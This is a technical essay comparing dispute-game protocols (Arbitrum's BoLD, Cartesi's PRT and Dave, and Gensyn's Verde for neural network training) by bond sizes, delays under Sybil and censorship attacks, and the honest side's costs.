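Arbitrum chose the top bond of 3,600 ETH by considering what a delay would cost users if they all wanted to withdraw at once. In October 2024, they had about $3.4 billion in the rollup, so an extra week's delay would have cost them about $3.27 million in lost interest at 5 percent a year. The bond was worth about $9.2 million at the price Arbitrum used then, nearly three times that loss.

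Arbitrum gives the resource ratio as 6.46, assuming very high gas prices, so the honest side needs 15.5 percent of what the attacker spends. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* instead gives a ratio of 10 and says that 100 million dollars in bonds could repel a billion-dollar attack. The bonds now in use don't fit that ratio, since 3,600 divided by 555 is about 6.5. At a ratio of 6.46, defending against the same attack would take about 155 million dollars.

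Even this ratio holds only for large attacks, because it leaves out the honest side's own top-level bond. The following table includes that bond but ignores gas. It assumes that each false claim forces the honest side to post one middle-level bond and that the attacker posts none at that level.

| False claims | Attacker's bonds (ETH) | Honest side's bonds (ETH) | Attacker's bonds per ETH of honest bonds |
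|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 4,155 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 36,000 | 9,150 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 360,000 | 59,100 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 3,600,000 | 558,600 | 6.4 |

To answer a single false claim, the honest side has to put up more money than the attacker. Unlike the attacker, it gets the money back, but it must have it when the dispute begins. The first 3,600 ETH is usually already in place, because the rollup needs at least one party to post claims in normal times.

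Few people can put up 3,600 ETH, so Arbitrum provides contracts that let strangers pool money behind a claim. Contributors don't have to trust one another because each can check the claim by running the computation. They have about 6.4 days to collect the money after a false claim appears. Pooling partly addresses the objection that large bonds shut out small participants, but it works only if enough people notice the attack and contribute in time.

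The winners get their own money back and little more. According to Arbitrum's FAQ, 1 percent of the confiscated bonds goes to those who posted bonds during the dispute, and the rest goes to a treasury controlled by the project's token holders. A larger reward could help an attacker, who might post the honest bonds too and collect the reward for defeating its own false claims.

### Machines and block space

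An attacker can exhaust the honest side's computing power as well as its money. The honest side may have to prepare replies to N false claims at the same time, and the proof of the time limit assumes that this takes no longer than preparing one. Alvarez and colleagues therefore say that honest parties must be able to acquire computing power in proportion to the attack. The work divides easily among machines because each reply is a separate job.

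On Arbitrum One this computing power is cheap. Arbitrum found that the heaviest part of a dispute takes about 2.5 hours on a rented server and costs about 2.50 dollars. Running a thousand such disputes at once would take a thousand servers and cost 2,500 dollars, a tiny amount compared with the bonds. Computing could cost much more relative to the bonds for a large training run, where recomputing even a short stretch may occupy thousands of GPUs.

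The referee also has limited capacity, which the formal model ignores. By the figures in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, 60 moves at 500,000 gas each use 30 million gas, the limit for a whole Ethereum block when the paper appeared. If every dispute went to its last step, the honest replies to about 50,000 false claims would fill every block for a week. At 3,600 ETH each, that many top-level claims would cost more ETH than exists, but a protocol with small bonds would not have this protection. Lower-level claims are also much cheaper, with 45 at the lowest level costing the same as one at the top.

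Where proofs are cheap enough, the honest side can avoid most of this work by proving the whole computation once an attack becomes large. Shoup estimates that a full proof of one hour of Arbitrum One's activity would cost at most 0.8 ETH. In his proposed variant, defenders would switch to this proof after about ten false claims, and their total cost would stay below 1.8 ETH no matter how many more arrived. Proving every hour's activity, disputed or not, could cost about $14 million a year, so he keeps the dispute game for normal times. Full proofs of large training runs are still too expensive for this approach.

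### Experience since the launch

Arbitrum advises the operators of most other rollups to adopt BoLD but let only approved parties participate, because unknown attackers might be able to outspend the defenders. Its own smaller rollup, Arbitrum Nova, uses BoLD with this restriction. Nova held only about 46 million dollars, so a bond of 3,600 ETH would have been worth about a fifth of everything on it, while smaller bonds would have made delay too cheap. BoLD can therefore replace a list of approved parties only where enough money is at stake to justify large bonds and attract defenders who can pay them.

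There is little sign that anyone has fought a serious dispute on Arbitrum One. The demonstration in Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays a dispute from a test network. A reader replying to Shoup's note said of bisection games in general that "it's really not happening". The bonds may be deterring attackers, as Arbitrum intended, but no large attack is known to have tested the calculated ratio of 6.46.

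### Optimism's bond on every move

BoLD requires a bond for each new claim at each level, while a split costs only gas. Optimism, another large rollup project, released a dispute game in 2024 that requires a bond for every move. An attacker must risk more money at each turn to prolong that game, but the honest side must also post more money each time it replies.

As of April 2024, Alvarez and colleagues knew of no analysis establishing the security of Optimism's game, and they left a comparison for later work.

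## Cartesi's tournaments, in which false claims eliminate one another

In BoLD, the honest side may have to make a thousand replies to a thousand false claims. Cartesi's tournaments instead match false claims against each other, eliminating most of them before the honest side has to respond. The honest side then needs little money or computing power, but the dispute takes longer.

### A knockout bracket

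Nehab and Teixeira call their protocol Permissionless Refereed Tournaments, or PRT. Each party posts a computation hash, which fixes every answer the claim's defenders can give. The referee merges identical claims, then pairs the distinct claims for matches. Each match is a bisection game between two claims. The loser is eliminated and the winner goes on to the next round.

A match works even if both claims are false. Bisection finds the first step at which they differ, and since they agree on the state before that step, at most one can be right about the state after it. Every match therefore removes at least one false claim, and each round removes about half of those left.

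The honest side plays only one match per round. It needs nine rounds to outlast 300 false claims and 20 to outlast a million. In Nehab and Teixeira's test with 300 false claims, a match took about eight minutes. They estimate that the nine rounds would take 72 minutes if every party had its own processor core.

PRT's original description has no model of censorship. Alvarez and colleagues, who designed BoLD, worked out what happens if PRT faces the same attacker as BoLD. Each claim then needs about a week on its clock, because the attacker may use its whole censorship budget on a single match. When two Sybils meet, one can let its week run out and lose, while the other keeps its full week for the next round. The attacker can therefore make every round last a week without blocking any messages.

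If each claim has one clock for the whole tournament, and T is the challenge period, N false claims can delay the verdict by up to

T × (1 + ⌈log₂(1 + N)⌉),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra T at the front is the week during which the attacker actually blocks messages. With eight false claims there are nine claims in all, which take four rounds. The dispute lasts four weeks without censorship and five with it, compared with one and two weeks in BoLD. A million false claims take 20 weeks, or 21 with censorship. Each further week costs the attacker about twice as many bonds, but the first few weeks are cheap.

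### Tournaments inside matches

The delay grows much faster when the claims are sparse computation hashes. A match then narrows the dispute to an interval instead of a single step, and the referee opens a new tournament over that interval. The match can't finish until the tournament inside it does, so the numbers of rounds at each level are multiplied together.

Suppose there are three levels and the attacker posts four false claims in each tournament. With the true claim, each tournament has five claims and takes three rounds, which last three weeks in total at the lowest level. Each match at the middle level contains one of these three-week tournaments, so a middle-level tournament takes nine weeks, and a top-level tournament takes 27. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that this attack needs fewer than 80 bonds. With two levels and eight false claims per tournament, the delay is 16 weeks.

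They had to supply the timing rules for several levels themselves, because Nehab and Teixeira had given none. They concluded that there was no obvious way to make PRT practical, because a single level required too much hashing and several levels took months. In their paper on PRT's successor, Dave, Nehab and colleagues later agreed that PRT settled disputes too slowly, though they said it already gave the honest side enough protection against resource exhaustion attacks.

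### Forgiving a loss

Dave avoids the tournaments inside matches by letting a cryptographic proof settle a larger final step, so the dispute needs only one level.

Dave also makes the clocks much shorter. PRT gives every claim a week because a single loss eliminates it, and that loss might be due to censorship. Dave's referee instead allows each claim a number of losses before eliminating it.

At the start of each round, the referee divides the surviving claims into small groups of size G. Every claim plays all the others in its group at the same time. A claim that wins all its matches receives no demotion, and every other claim in the group receives one. A claim with K demotions is eliminated, and the dispute ends when a single claim is left and at least a week has passed.

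Nehab and colleagues recommend groups of four and a limit of 21 demotions. They allow each side one hour for its moves in a match, plus a grace period of eight hours. Each side therefore starts every match with nine hours on its clock, and a round lasts 18 hours.

To make the true claim lose a match, the attacker has to block the honest side's messages for more than eight hours, since the honest side needs only one of its nine hours. Blocking messages during that period can make the true claim lose all three of its matches, but this counts as only one demotion. Inflicting 21 demotions would take more than 21 × 8 = 168 hours of censorship, so an attacker who can censor for at most a week can demote the true claim at most 20 times and can never eliminate it.

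A Sybil that keeps missing deadlines has no such protection. The referee doesn't have to determine whether censorship caused a particular missed deadline, because censorship can't explain 21 losses. The attacker also has only one week of censorship for the whole dispute, whereas PRT must allow for a week in every round.

### Pairing claims with similar records

The length of the dispute depends heavily on who plays whom. Suppose each group has two players and the attacker could choose the pairs. It would pick half of its Sybils to sacrifice and pair each with one it wanted to keep. After 21 rounds, the sacrificed half would be out and the other half would have no demotions. The attacker could then repeat this with the survivors.

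At 18 hours per round, each cycle takes nearly 16 days. A million Sybils would last about 20 cycles, or roughly ten months, which is longer than under PRT.

The referee prevents this by sorting the claims by number of demotions before it forms the groups. Claims without a demotion must then play each other, so the attacker cannot keep half of its Sybils undemoted by pairing them with ones that have already lost. With groups of four, only a quarter of the undemoted claims stay undemoted after each round, so ten rounds reduce a million of them to about one.

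An example dispute has one true claim and three false ones, X, Y and Z. Each group has two claims, three demotions eliminate a claim, and nobody blocks messages.

| Round | Results | Demotions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true beats X, Y beats Z | true 0, Y 0, X 1, Z 1 |
| 2 | true beats Y, X beats Z | true 0, X 1, Y 1, Z 2 |
| 3 | true beats X, Y beats Z | true 0, Y 1, X 2, Z out |
| 4 | true beats Y, X has no opponent | true 0, X 2, Y 2 |
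| 5 | true beats X, Y has no opponent | true 0, Y 2, X out |
| 6 | true beats Y | Y out |

The true claim caused six of the nine demotions, and the false claims caused the other three among themselves. With many Sybils, the false claims cause almost all of the demotions.

The attacker's only real choice came in round 3, when it controlled both Y, which had one demotion, and Z, which had two. It saved Y. If it had saved Z instead, all three false claims would have had two demotions, and the dispute would have ended after five rounds. In a large dispute, too, the attacker can affect the outcome only in the few groups that contain claims with different numbers of demotions.

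### How many rounds Dave can take

Nehab and colleagues prove that a dispute among N claims takes

O(K + log_G N + √(K log_G N))

rounds, where O means "at most a constant multiple of". The proof counts claims by their number of demotions. Let d(j, k) be the number of claims with exactly k demotions after j rounds. In a group whose members all have the same number, one claim stays where it is and the other G − 1 move up by one. The attacker can choose which Sybil stays but not how many do. This gives

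d(j, k) ≤ (1/G) × d(j − 1, k) + ((G − 1)/G) × d(j − 1, k − 1) + 4,

where the 4 more than covers the effect of groups with mixed records.

Apart from that small correction, the claims spread out as if each lost every round with probability (G − 1)/G. The number with k demotions after j rounds is then N times the binomial probability of k losses in j rounds. With groups of four, an average claim reaches its 21st demotion after 28 rounds. A few out of a million last much longer, which is why the bound contains the log_G N terms.

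For every k below K, the binomial part falls below one claim within

4K + log_G N + 2√(K log_G N)

rounds. After that, the corrections allow at most 4k + 1 claims with k demotions, however many Sybils the attacker started with.

The rest of the proof removes these stragglers. Suppose at most one claim, the leader, has fewer than k demotions. If the attacker protects the leader, the leader keeps winning its group, and the claims with k demotions fall behind. If the attacker lets the leader lose, it soon joins them. In either case, a limited number of further rounds leaves at most one claim with k demotions or fewer. Repeating the argument up to K adds at most 9K rounds, for a total of no more than

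13K + log_G N + 2√(K log_G N).

This holds even if the attacker controls the true claim's results as well as those of its Sybils, so it also covers censorship.

For a million claims with G = 4 and K = 21, Dave's proved limit is about 312 rounds, or 33 weeks. PRT with a single level would finish in 21 weeks under the same conditions. Judged by its proved limit, Dave is faster than PRT only for attacks with more than ten billion Sybils. The case for Dave at realistic sizes therefore depends on calculations that give a much lower figure than the proof.

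To find the attacker's best strategy, Nehab and colleagues wrote a program that tried every possible choice in smaller disputes. They ran it for groups of 2, 3, 5 and 9, for limits of 9 to 12 demotions, and for up to 4,096 claims. In every case, the attacker could cause the maximum delay by saving the claim with fewer demotions, except when that would end the dispute and the alternative would not.

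They then assumed that the same rule is best for larger disputes and calculated how many rounds it produces. The program did not test groups of four, a limit of 21, or a million claims, all of which are in the recommended settings. A full search at a limit of 21 is infeasible because the attacker may have up to 2²⁰ choices in a single round. The pattern in the smaller cases is strong evidence that the rule is best, but a better strategy could still exist. Such a strategy could only make the dispute longer, because the argument that the true claim survives doesn't depend on the search.

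### A million Sybils

Nehab and colleagues calculated the following delays, in days, for their recommended settings. Without censorship, the delay is 18 hours multiplied by the number of rounds.

| Sybils | Rounds without censorship | Days without censorship | Days with a full week of censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29 | 21.75 | 36.75 |
| 256 | 36 | 27 | 42 |
| 65,536 | 44 | 33 | 48 |
| 1,048,576 | 47 | 35.25 | 50.25 |
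| 4.3 billion | 57 | 42.75 | 57.75 |

From the third row to the fourth, the number of Sybils grows sixteenfold, but the dispute takes only three more rounds. Censorship adds 15 days in every row because the attacker can force the true claim to lose 20 extra rounds. According to the paper's summary, disputes take two to five challenge periods. With a million Sybils, this is true only if the attacker does not censor messages. Otherwise, the dispute takes about seven weeks.

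In the paper's main example, the attacker posts a million false claims with a bond of 3 ether each and loses 3 million ether. The honest side plays three matches in each of 47 rounds. At about 0.05 ether per match, it spends

3 × 0.05 × 47 ≈ 7 ether,

and also posts a bond of 3 ether. It gets all of this back at the end. The resource ratio is therefore about 430,000. With a full week of censorship there would be 67 rounds, and the honest side's expenses would rise to about 10 ether.

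In BoLD, a large bond limits how many false claims an attacker can force the honest side to answer. In Cartesi's tournaments, the honest side's expenses hardly depend on that number, so the bond can be small. Nehab and colleagues chose 3 ether so that the bond from even a single defeated Sybil would be enough to repay the honest side. They say that a mispriced bond, or none at all, would not endanger the verdict.

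The designers base the cost per match on their experience with PRT's code. According to *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a 2025 forum post by one of them, each side makes five moves of about 90,000 gas each, at a pessimistic price of 100 gwei (a ten-millionth of an ether) per unit of gas. Of the two hours allowed for moves, one is for getting messages onto the blockchain and the other is for producing the cryptographic proof. Producing the proof takes about 5,000 times as long as running the step it covers, so a step can contain at most about 0.72 seconds of ordinary computing.

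A slower computation would need longer rounds. In Dave, adding an hour to each round would lengthen the dispute in the million-Sybil example by 47 hours.

The referee's capacity could also become a problem at this scale. A million claims in groups of four play 1.5 million matches in the first round. If each match had just one move of 90,000 gas, those moves would use more than 80 percent of Ethereum's capacity over 18 hours, assuming the limit of 30 million gas per block used in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*. The attacker would have to pay for most of this gas, but the honest side would have to compete for the remaining space to get its messages processed.

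### Comparing the costs with BoLD's

Nehab and colleagues compared the protocols under an attack costing 3 million ether. All three authors worked for Cartesi's research group, and they chose an attack large enough for Dave's low expenses to matter most. They assumed no censorship when calculating the delays.

| Protocol | Bond (ether) | Honest side's other expenses (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
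| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| PRT, one level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| BoLD, one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

The last row describes the kind of BoLD that Arbitrum One uses. Shoup, one of BoLD's designers, objects to comparing it with Dave, because Dave relies on cryptographic proofs for its final step and three-level BoLD does not. With the same kind of proof, BoLD needs only one level, and he estimates that its total cost is also about 4,000 ether, still 400 times what Dave requires. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* makes a similar comparison for an attack of 1 million ether and lists a delay of three weeks for Dave, but that figure fits only a faster variant whose worst case nobody has proved or searched for.

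In this variant, the referee records exactly how long each claim has gone without a move, beyond the time its moves require, and eliminates the claim once the total exceeds a week. A round then takes ten hours instead of 18, and a million Sybils could delay the verdict by less than 20 days. Nehab and colleagues conjecture that the attacker's best strategy stays the same.

Shoup's main criticism is that small attacks on Dave are too cheap. Even in the faster variant he uses, with ten-hour rounds, a single Sybil can lose 21 times in a row and make the dispute last 8.75 days, 1.75 days longer than the normal week. Eight false claims can stretch it to 12 days. With 18-hour rounds, a single Sybil can make the dispute last almost 16 days. In single-level BoLD, an attacker who does not block messages adds only a few hours, no matter how much they spend.

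He then asks whether a bond of 3 ether would discourage such an attack. Arbitrum One's users held about 1 million ether there in April 2025. If they were all trying to withdraw it, an extra delay of 1.75 days would cost them around 200 ether in interest at 5 percent a year. When a reader asked about ordinary conditions, Shoup calculated a loss of only 1.4 ether at the recent rate of withdrawals, which is less than the bond. But a few customers withdraw 100,000 ether at once, and delaying such a withdrawal would cost about 24 ether. A bond somewhat above 3 ether would exceed the loss in most cases and still be far below BoLD's.

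Nehab and colleagues consider the risk of a false verdict more serious than a delay. Someone with about 6.5 times as much money as the honest side could defeat three-level BoLD and take everything on the rollup, and such a prize could attract a very rich attacker. In Dave, the same attacker could only delay the result by a few weeks, so an owner who can wait would probably prefer it. BoLD suits users who need a quick answer and are well funded.

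### Trading delay against effort

Dave already lets a designer shorten the delay by choosing larger groups, but the honest side must then play more matches at once. With the best grace period for each size, a million Sybils can delay the verdict by 56 days in groups of two, where the honest side plays one match at a time. The delay falls to 34 days in groups of four, with three matches at once, and to 26 days in groups of eight, with seven.

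Alvarez and colleagues propose a hybrid that covers the whole range between PRT and BoLD. It is a knockout tournament in which each match is a BoLD dispute among m claims. With m = 2 it is PRT, and if m includes every claim it is BoLD. The time it takes is at most

(T + D) × ⌈log_m(1 + N)⌉ + T,

where D is the few hours that an honest party needs for its moves in one match. The next table applies this to one true claim and 999,999 false ones, leaving out those hours.

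| Claims per match | Rounds | Longest dispute, with censorship | Opponents at once | Opponents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (BoLD) | 1 | 2 weeks | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 3 weeks | 999 | 1,998 |
| 100 | 3 | 4 weeks | 99 | 297 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 weeks | 9 | 54 |
| 2 (PRT) | 20 | 21 weeks | 1 | 20 |

One extra week reduces the honest side's work by a factor of 500, and a second reduces it by a further factor of nearly seven. After that, each additional week saves less. The two extremes are therefore poor choices against a very large attack if the honest side can handle about a hundred opponents at once.

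If the honest side can play only three matches at a time, Dave is faster than the hybrid. With a million claims, Dave would take about seven weeks under full censorship, while the hybrid, using matches of four claims, would take up to 11 weeks. But the honest side would pay more in fees in Dave, because it would play 201 matches there and face only 30 opponents in the hybrid.

The hybrid saves time by opening each round on a fixed schedule. A claim whose match ended late can join the next round late. Alvarez and colleagues sketch a proof that this is safe, because any censorship in an early round could equally have happened in the last one. They leave a multi-level version for later work.

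A reader of *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* suggested a similar design with groups of 50, in which a claim moves on as soon as it has won all its matches. A million Sybils could delay this tournament by about four weeks. The honest side would play 196 matches, almost as many as in Dave, but 49 at a time. Dave's designer agreed with the reasoning but warned that the honest side might need 50 GPUs to produce its proofs. When the reader lengthened the matches so that ordinary hardware would suffice, the delay came to 33 days, about the same as Dave's 35.

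A tournament can also put every claim in a single group, which Shoup calls "single round Dave". This has the short delay of BoLD, and because separate matches store less on the blockchain than BoLD's shared graph, each false claim costs the honest side about 0.08 ether instead of 1.3. Against an attacker with 3 million ether, the best bond is about 500 ether and the honest side needs about 1,000 ether in total.

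Kailua, a dispute protocol on the rollup BOB, resembles Shoup's proposal to switch to a full proof when there are many false claims, according to a reply to his note. Cartesi's *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man* argues against replacing the game entirely with a proof that answers each challenge, on the grounds that this combines the disadvantages of dispute games with those of proving everything.

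*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) aims to reduce the money that the honest side must have at the start. Its tournament begins with a knockout bracket that leaves one claim. The claimant must then defend that claim against everyone who has registered a challenge, first one challenger, then perhaps two, then four, and pays for each larger round with the bonds won in the round before. A thousand challengers therefore take about ten rounds, and an honest claimant needs no more money at the start than it would against one.

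This works only against a weaker attacker than BoLD and Dave assume. Lerner and Futoransky use no chess clocks and assume that blocking a message for a whole deadline would cost an attacker more than it could gain. Bitcoin can't arrange matches during a dispute, so participants must sign transactions for every possible pairing beforehand. Lerner and Futoransky consider this practical for about a thousand participants, but it prevents newcomers from joining once a dispute has begun.

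### What Cartesi has built

Cartesi uses the name Dave both for the tournament with demotions and for its fraud-proof software, which is based on PRT according to a post on the company's governance forum. The shared name makes it easy to overstate what is in use. Cartesi's documentation page *fraud proofs* lists both PRT and Dave among the mechanisms of its system.

In 2025, *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* reported that Dave had no complete implementation. The PRT code used pairs and let winners start their next match without waiting for the rest of the round. Dave's delays and expenses are therefore calculated rather than measured, while BoLD is already in use on Arbitrum One.

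## Verde, a dispute game for neural network training

Rollup disputes end at one instruction of a simulated processor, or at a short stretch of instructions with a cryptographic proof. This works badly for neural networks, which run on GPUs that do thousands of calculations at once, because translating that work into single instructions makes it very slow. Verde instead divides a training run into steps and each step into operators. When two trainers disagree, the referee finds the first step where they differ, then the first operator in that step where they differ, and recomputes at most that operator.

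### Earlier games for neural networks

*Agatha* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) splits disputes about inference by operator. It uses the model's computational graph, which lists the operators and shows where each one sends its results. The parties first find the operator on which they differ, then the single addition or multiplication inside it. VGG16, an image classifier, has 186 operators but about 30 billion of these basic calculations. Listing them all would take more than 600 gigabytes, so the parties list only those inside the disputed operator. Across three image models, inference took an average of 3 percent longer than usual. Zheng, Chen and colleagues estimate that a simulated processor of the kind used in rollups would have been about 600 times slower.

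In *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), the parties also find the disputed operator first, but then narrow the dispute to one instruction of a simulated processor, so the game covers programs other than neural networks as well. *opML* focuses on inference and only sketches an extension to training, in which the parties would find the disputed training step before the operator.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) built a dispute game for neural network training in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* and tested it on models of up to 117 million parameters. A trainer and an auditor search for the first checkpoint on which they differ. The search does not narrow the dispute any further, so to decide who is right, a judge has to repeat all the training between the previous checkpoint and that one.

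Arun and colleagues worked out how to narrow a dispute from a whole training run to one operator, including in the backward pass and the optimizer's update. They also designed the hashes so that a trainer cannot change its claims during the dispute. To get the same results on different machines, Agatha does most of its arithmetic in integers, whereas Verde keeps floating-point numbers and uses a library called RepOps to fix the order of the calculations.

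### What everyone must agree on first

Before training begins, the client specifies the initial weights, the training data and their order, the optimizer and its settings, the batch size, the random seeds and the computational graph. If the client leaves a choice open, two honest trainers may choose differently and end up with different weights. The referee would then reject one of them even though neither cheated.

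Ordinary training software usually changes the order of the data when the number of GPUs changes (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026). The paper describes a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that Gensyn, the company behind Verde, trained so that outsiders can check every step. Its training software computes the order of all documents from the random seed, joins them into one stream and cuts the stream into pieces of 4,097 tokens. Adding GPUs changes which GPU loads a piece, but not which pieces belong to a given step.

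The graph has to cover a complete training step, so the trainers take the forward-pass graph supplied by the client and extend it to the backward pass and the optimizer's update by the standard rules of automatic differentiation. They then sort the operators so that each comes after the ones it depends on, which gives everyone the same numbered list. The referee needs the graph, the initial weights and the data, but not the computing power to train the model.

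### Phase 1: finding the training step

Each trainer sends the referee the hash of its final checkpoint. If the two hashes match, there is no dispute. If they differ, the two runs must have first diverged at some training step, since both started from the same weights.

Hashing the state after every step would make that step easy to find, but large states take a long time to hash. On a computer with an Apple M3 chip, Arun and colleagues needed about 2.5 seconds to hash the weights and Adam's records for a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. Hashing every state of the larger model over a million training steps would take that computer about 174 days.

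The trainers therefore save and hash only N checkpoints during training, at regular intervals. In a dispute, they send the referee these N hashes, and the referee finds the first one on which they differ. The trainers then rerun the interval that ends at that checkpoint, saving N checkpoints within it, and repeat the process until the interval is a single step. They send all N hashes at once because binary search would need more rounds and a hundred hashes take up only 3.2 kilobytes.

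Suppose a run has a million steps, N is 100, and one trainer makes an error at step 734,562.

| Level | Distance between checkpoints | Steps each trainer repeats first | Steps still in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 steps | none | 730,001 to 740,000 |
| 2 | 100 steps | 10,000 | 734,501 to 734,600 |
| 3 | 1 step | 100 | 734,562 |

Each trainer hashes 300 states in all. At 15 seconds each, this takes 75 minutes instead of 174 days.

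### Phase 2: finding the operator

Both trainers now accept the checkpoint before step 734,562 but disagree about the one after it. The referee could settle the dispute by repeating the step, but for the 8-billion-parameter model it would have to download a 96-gigabyte checkpoint and would need even more memory than that to run it.

Instead, the trainers repeat the step and make a record for every operator in it. Each record names the operator, its settings, the operators that supply its inputs and the operators that receive its outputs. It also contains a hash of every input and output tensor (array of numbers). Each trainer hashes each of its records and sends the referee the list of hashes. The referee finds the first position where the two lists differ and asks both trainers for the full record at that position.

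To prevent a trainer from giving one account of the step in phase 1 and another in phase 2, Verde defines the hash of a checkpoint as the root of a Merkle tree over the records of the step that produced it. Those records contain hashes of the updated weights and optimizer records, so the root also commits the trainer to the new state. In phase 2, the referee computes the root from each trainer's list and checks that it equals the hash the trainer gave in phase 1.

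### Wrong graph, wrong input or wrong output

The two records describe the same place in the graph, and all earlier records match. At most one of the two can be correct, and the referee compares them field by field.

If the trainers name different operators or connections, one of them has built the wrong graph, for example by leaving out an operator to save time. The referee looks up the correct entry in the client's graph.

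If the operator is the same but the hash of an input differs, the referee checks where that input should have come from. A weight matrix comes from the checkpoint before the step. Both trainers accept that checkpoint, so the referee asks each for a membership proof that its hash belongs to it. Only the correct hash has such a proof. Membership proofs also expose a trainer who has secretly replaced some of the training data. If the input comes from an earlier operator in the same step, the referee asks for that operator's record, which both trainers agree on and which lists the correct hash among the outputs.

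If the operator and the inputs match but the outputs differ, one trainer has miscalculated or tampered with the result. This is the only case where the referee has to compute anything. It gets the input tensors from the trainers, runs the operator and checks whose output is right. If the operator is too large for the referee, the trainers can split it into smaller ones and continue the search.

### What trainers and referee have to spend

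If nobody disagrees, the trainers only have to save and hash their checkpoints. In a dispute they also repeat 1/N of the run, then 1/N² of it, and so on:

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1).

This comes to 5.3 percent of the run for N = 20 and 1.01 percent for N = 100. In the example, each trainer repeats 10,101 of the million steps, including the disputed step, which it repeats in phase 2.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, Arun and colleagues give storage requirements of a few hundred gigabytes for N = 20 checkpoints and a few terabytes for N = 100. These figures cover only the weights, but a trainer also needs the Adam optimizer's state to restart from a checkpoint, which triples the size. With that state included, 20 checkpoints would take about 1.9 terabytes and 100 would take about 9.6 terabytes.

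The hashing times may also be too low, because they cover only the weights and Adam's records, while the Merkle tree over a step also requires hashes of all the tensors passed between operators. Arun and colleagues consider the hashing time negligible next to the training time, and it probably remains so with a hundred checkpoints.

Donaghy and colleagues found that hashing every training step of Gensyn's 1.6-billion-parameter model took about 6 seconds per step, regardless of how many machines they used. Hashing's share of the running time rose from 4.9 percent on one machine with eight GPUs to 21.4 percent on six such machines, because more machines finish the training part of each step sooner. At the higher rate, hashing would account for about six of the 28 days that the training took. They ran the hashing outside the GPUs, which meant copying the data across first, and they expect to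 avoid nearly all of the 6 seconds by hashing on the GPUs instead.

They also saved a full checkpoint every 100 steps. In a dispute over a run recorded this way, phase 1 would need no repeated training, because the hashes of all steps would already exist. The trainers would have to repeat at most 100 steps to make the records for phase 2.

According to Arun and colleagues, running one operator instead of a whole training step reduces the referee's computing and communication by about two orders of magnitude. In most language models, the largest operator multiplies keys and queries in the attention layer. The trainers can split it into matrix-vector multiplications that each need dozens of megabytes, and a regulator or customer could run one on a laptop.

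A blockchain could not do the referee's calculation. Zheng and colleagues calculate that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of integers on Ethereum would take more than 3 billion gas, enough to fill 100 blocks of 30 million gas each. Ethereum also has no built-in floating-point arithmetic, and Arun and colleagues leave a blockchain version of their referee to later work. Agatha avoids the problem by narrowing the dispute to a single addition or multiplication, which its referee carries out with a floating-point routine written for Ethereum. A dispute that reaches this step costs about as much as 86 ordinary transfers.

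In its announcement of Verde, Gensyn suggests a jury of verifiers as another possible referee. A jury could easily run a large operator. But if anyone could join the jury and it decided by vote, an attacker could fill it with Sybils.

The second full run is still the largest expense. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a cheaper variant in which one provider trains the model and another repeats one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints. A large penalty is supposed to make cheating unprofitable. If a trainer corrupts one interval out of 100, this check catches it only 1 percent of the time, so the penalty has to exceed 99 times the gain from cheating. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), so corrupting one interval may be enough for an attacker. The variant may work for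 routine commercial jobs, but it is a poor check on a trainer with a strong reason to corrupt one particular model.

*OVIG* (2026) also relies on checking random intervals, and the trainer learns which ones only after committing to its results. A committee does the checking, and the scheme assumes that most of its members are honest, so somebody has to control who may join.

### A Sybil that shares the right answer

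Arun and colleagues describe Verde for two trainers. For more than two, they assume that each trainer reports a different output and say that trainers with the same output can be merged into one. In a footnote, they add that the client can repeat the two-trainer game or arrange the trainers in a tournament.

If merged trainers behaved as one, an honest trainer could cope with many opponents. With N = 100, each dispute makes it repeat about 1 percent of the run. Against 1,000 different false outputs, it would repeat the equivalent of about ten full runs if it had to play every opponent, but about a tenth of a run if a tournament eliminated them in ten rounds.

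A trainer's first message contains only the hash of the final checkpoint, which commits the trainer to the last step and the final state but not to the earlier steps. Two trainers can therefore send the same first message and later give different hashes for the middle of the run.

This lets a Sybil lose on purpose, as in the two-party game. Suppose Sybil A reports the same true output as an honest trainer, and Sybil B reports a false one. A can copy the true output if the reports are public. If the referee merges A with the honest trainer and lets A answer for both, A can give a wrong hash for the 40th checkpoint and lose to B, which has trained honestly up to that point. The referee then rejects the output that A shares with the honest trainer and accepts B's false one.

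Arun and colleagues do not discuss this attack. It is an inference from the messages in their protocol, and it resembles the problem that Nehab and Teixeira found in tournaments between ordinary claims. Verde's guarantee that one honest trainer is enough holds when there are two trainers. With more than two, it depends on a rule about who may answer for a merged group, and the Verde paper does not give one.

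The obvious rules have drawbacks. If every member of the group may answer, the referee again has to settle disputes inside the group. If the referee merges no one and a defeat counts only against the trainer who played, the true output is safe, but an attacker can delay the verdict with sham games, as in Arbitrum's earlier protocol. For a 100-day training run, the referee would have to allow about a day per dispute, because an honest trainer needs that long to repeat 1 percent of the run. If a false claimant first played, one at a time, 999 accomplices who backed the true output, the honest trainer would wait 999 days for its turn.

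The earlier systems for inference have a similar weakness. In opML, one party submits a result and the others may challenge it one at a time. Conway and colleagues calculate that each dishonest challenger can delay the verdict by the length of one dispute, so if a dispute takes an hour, 1,000 Sybils can add about 42 days. Zheng and colleagues give a limit on the delay in Agatha that grows in the same way. Both groups assume that nobody can block honest messages.

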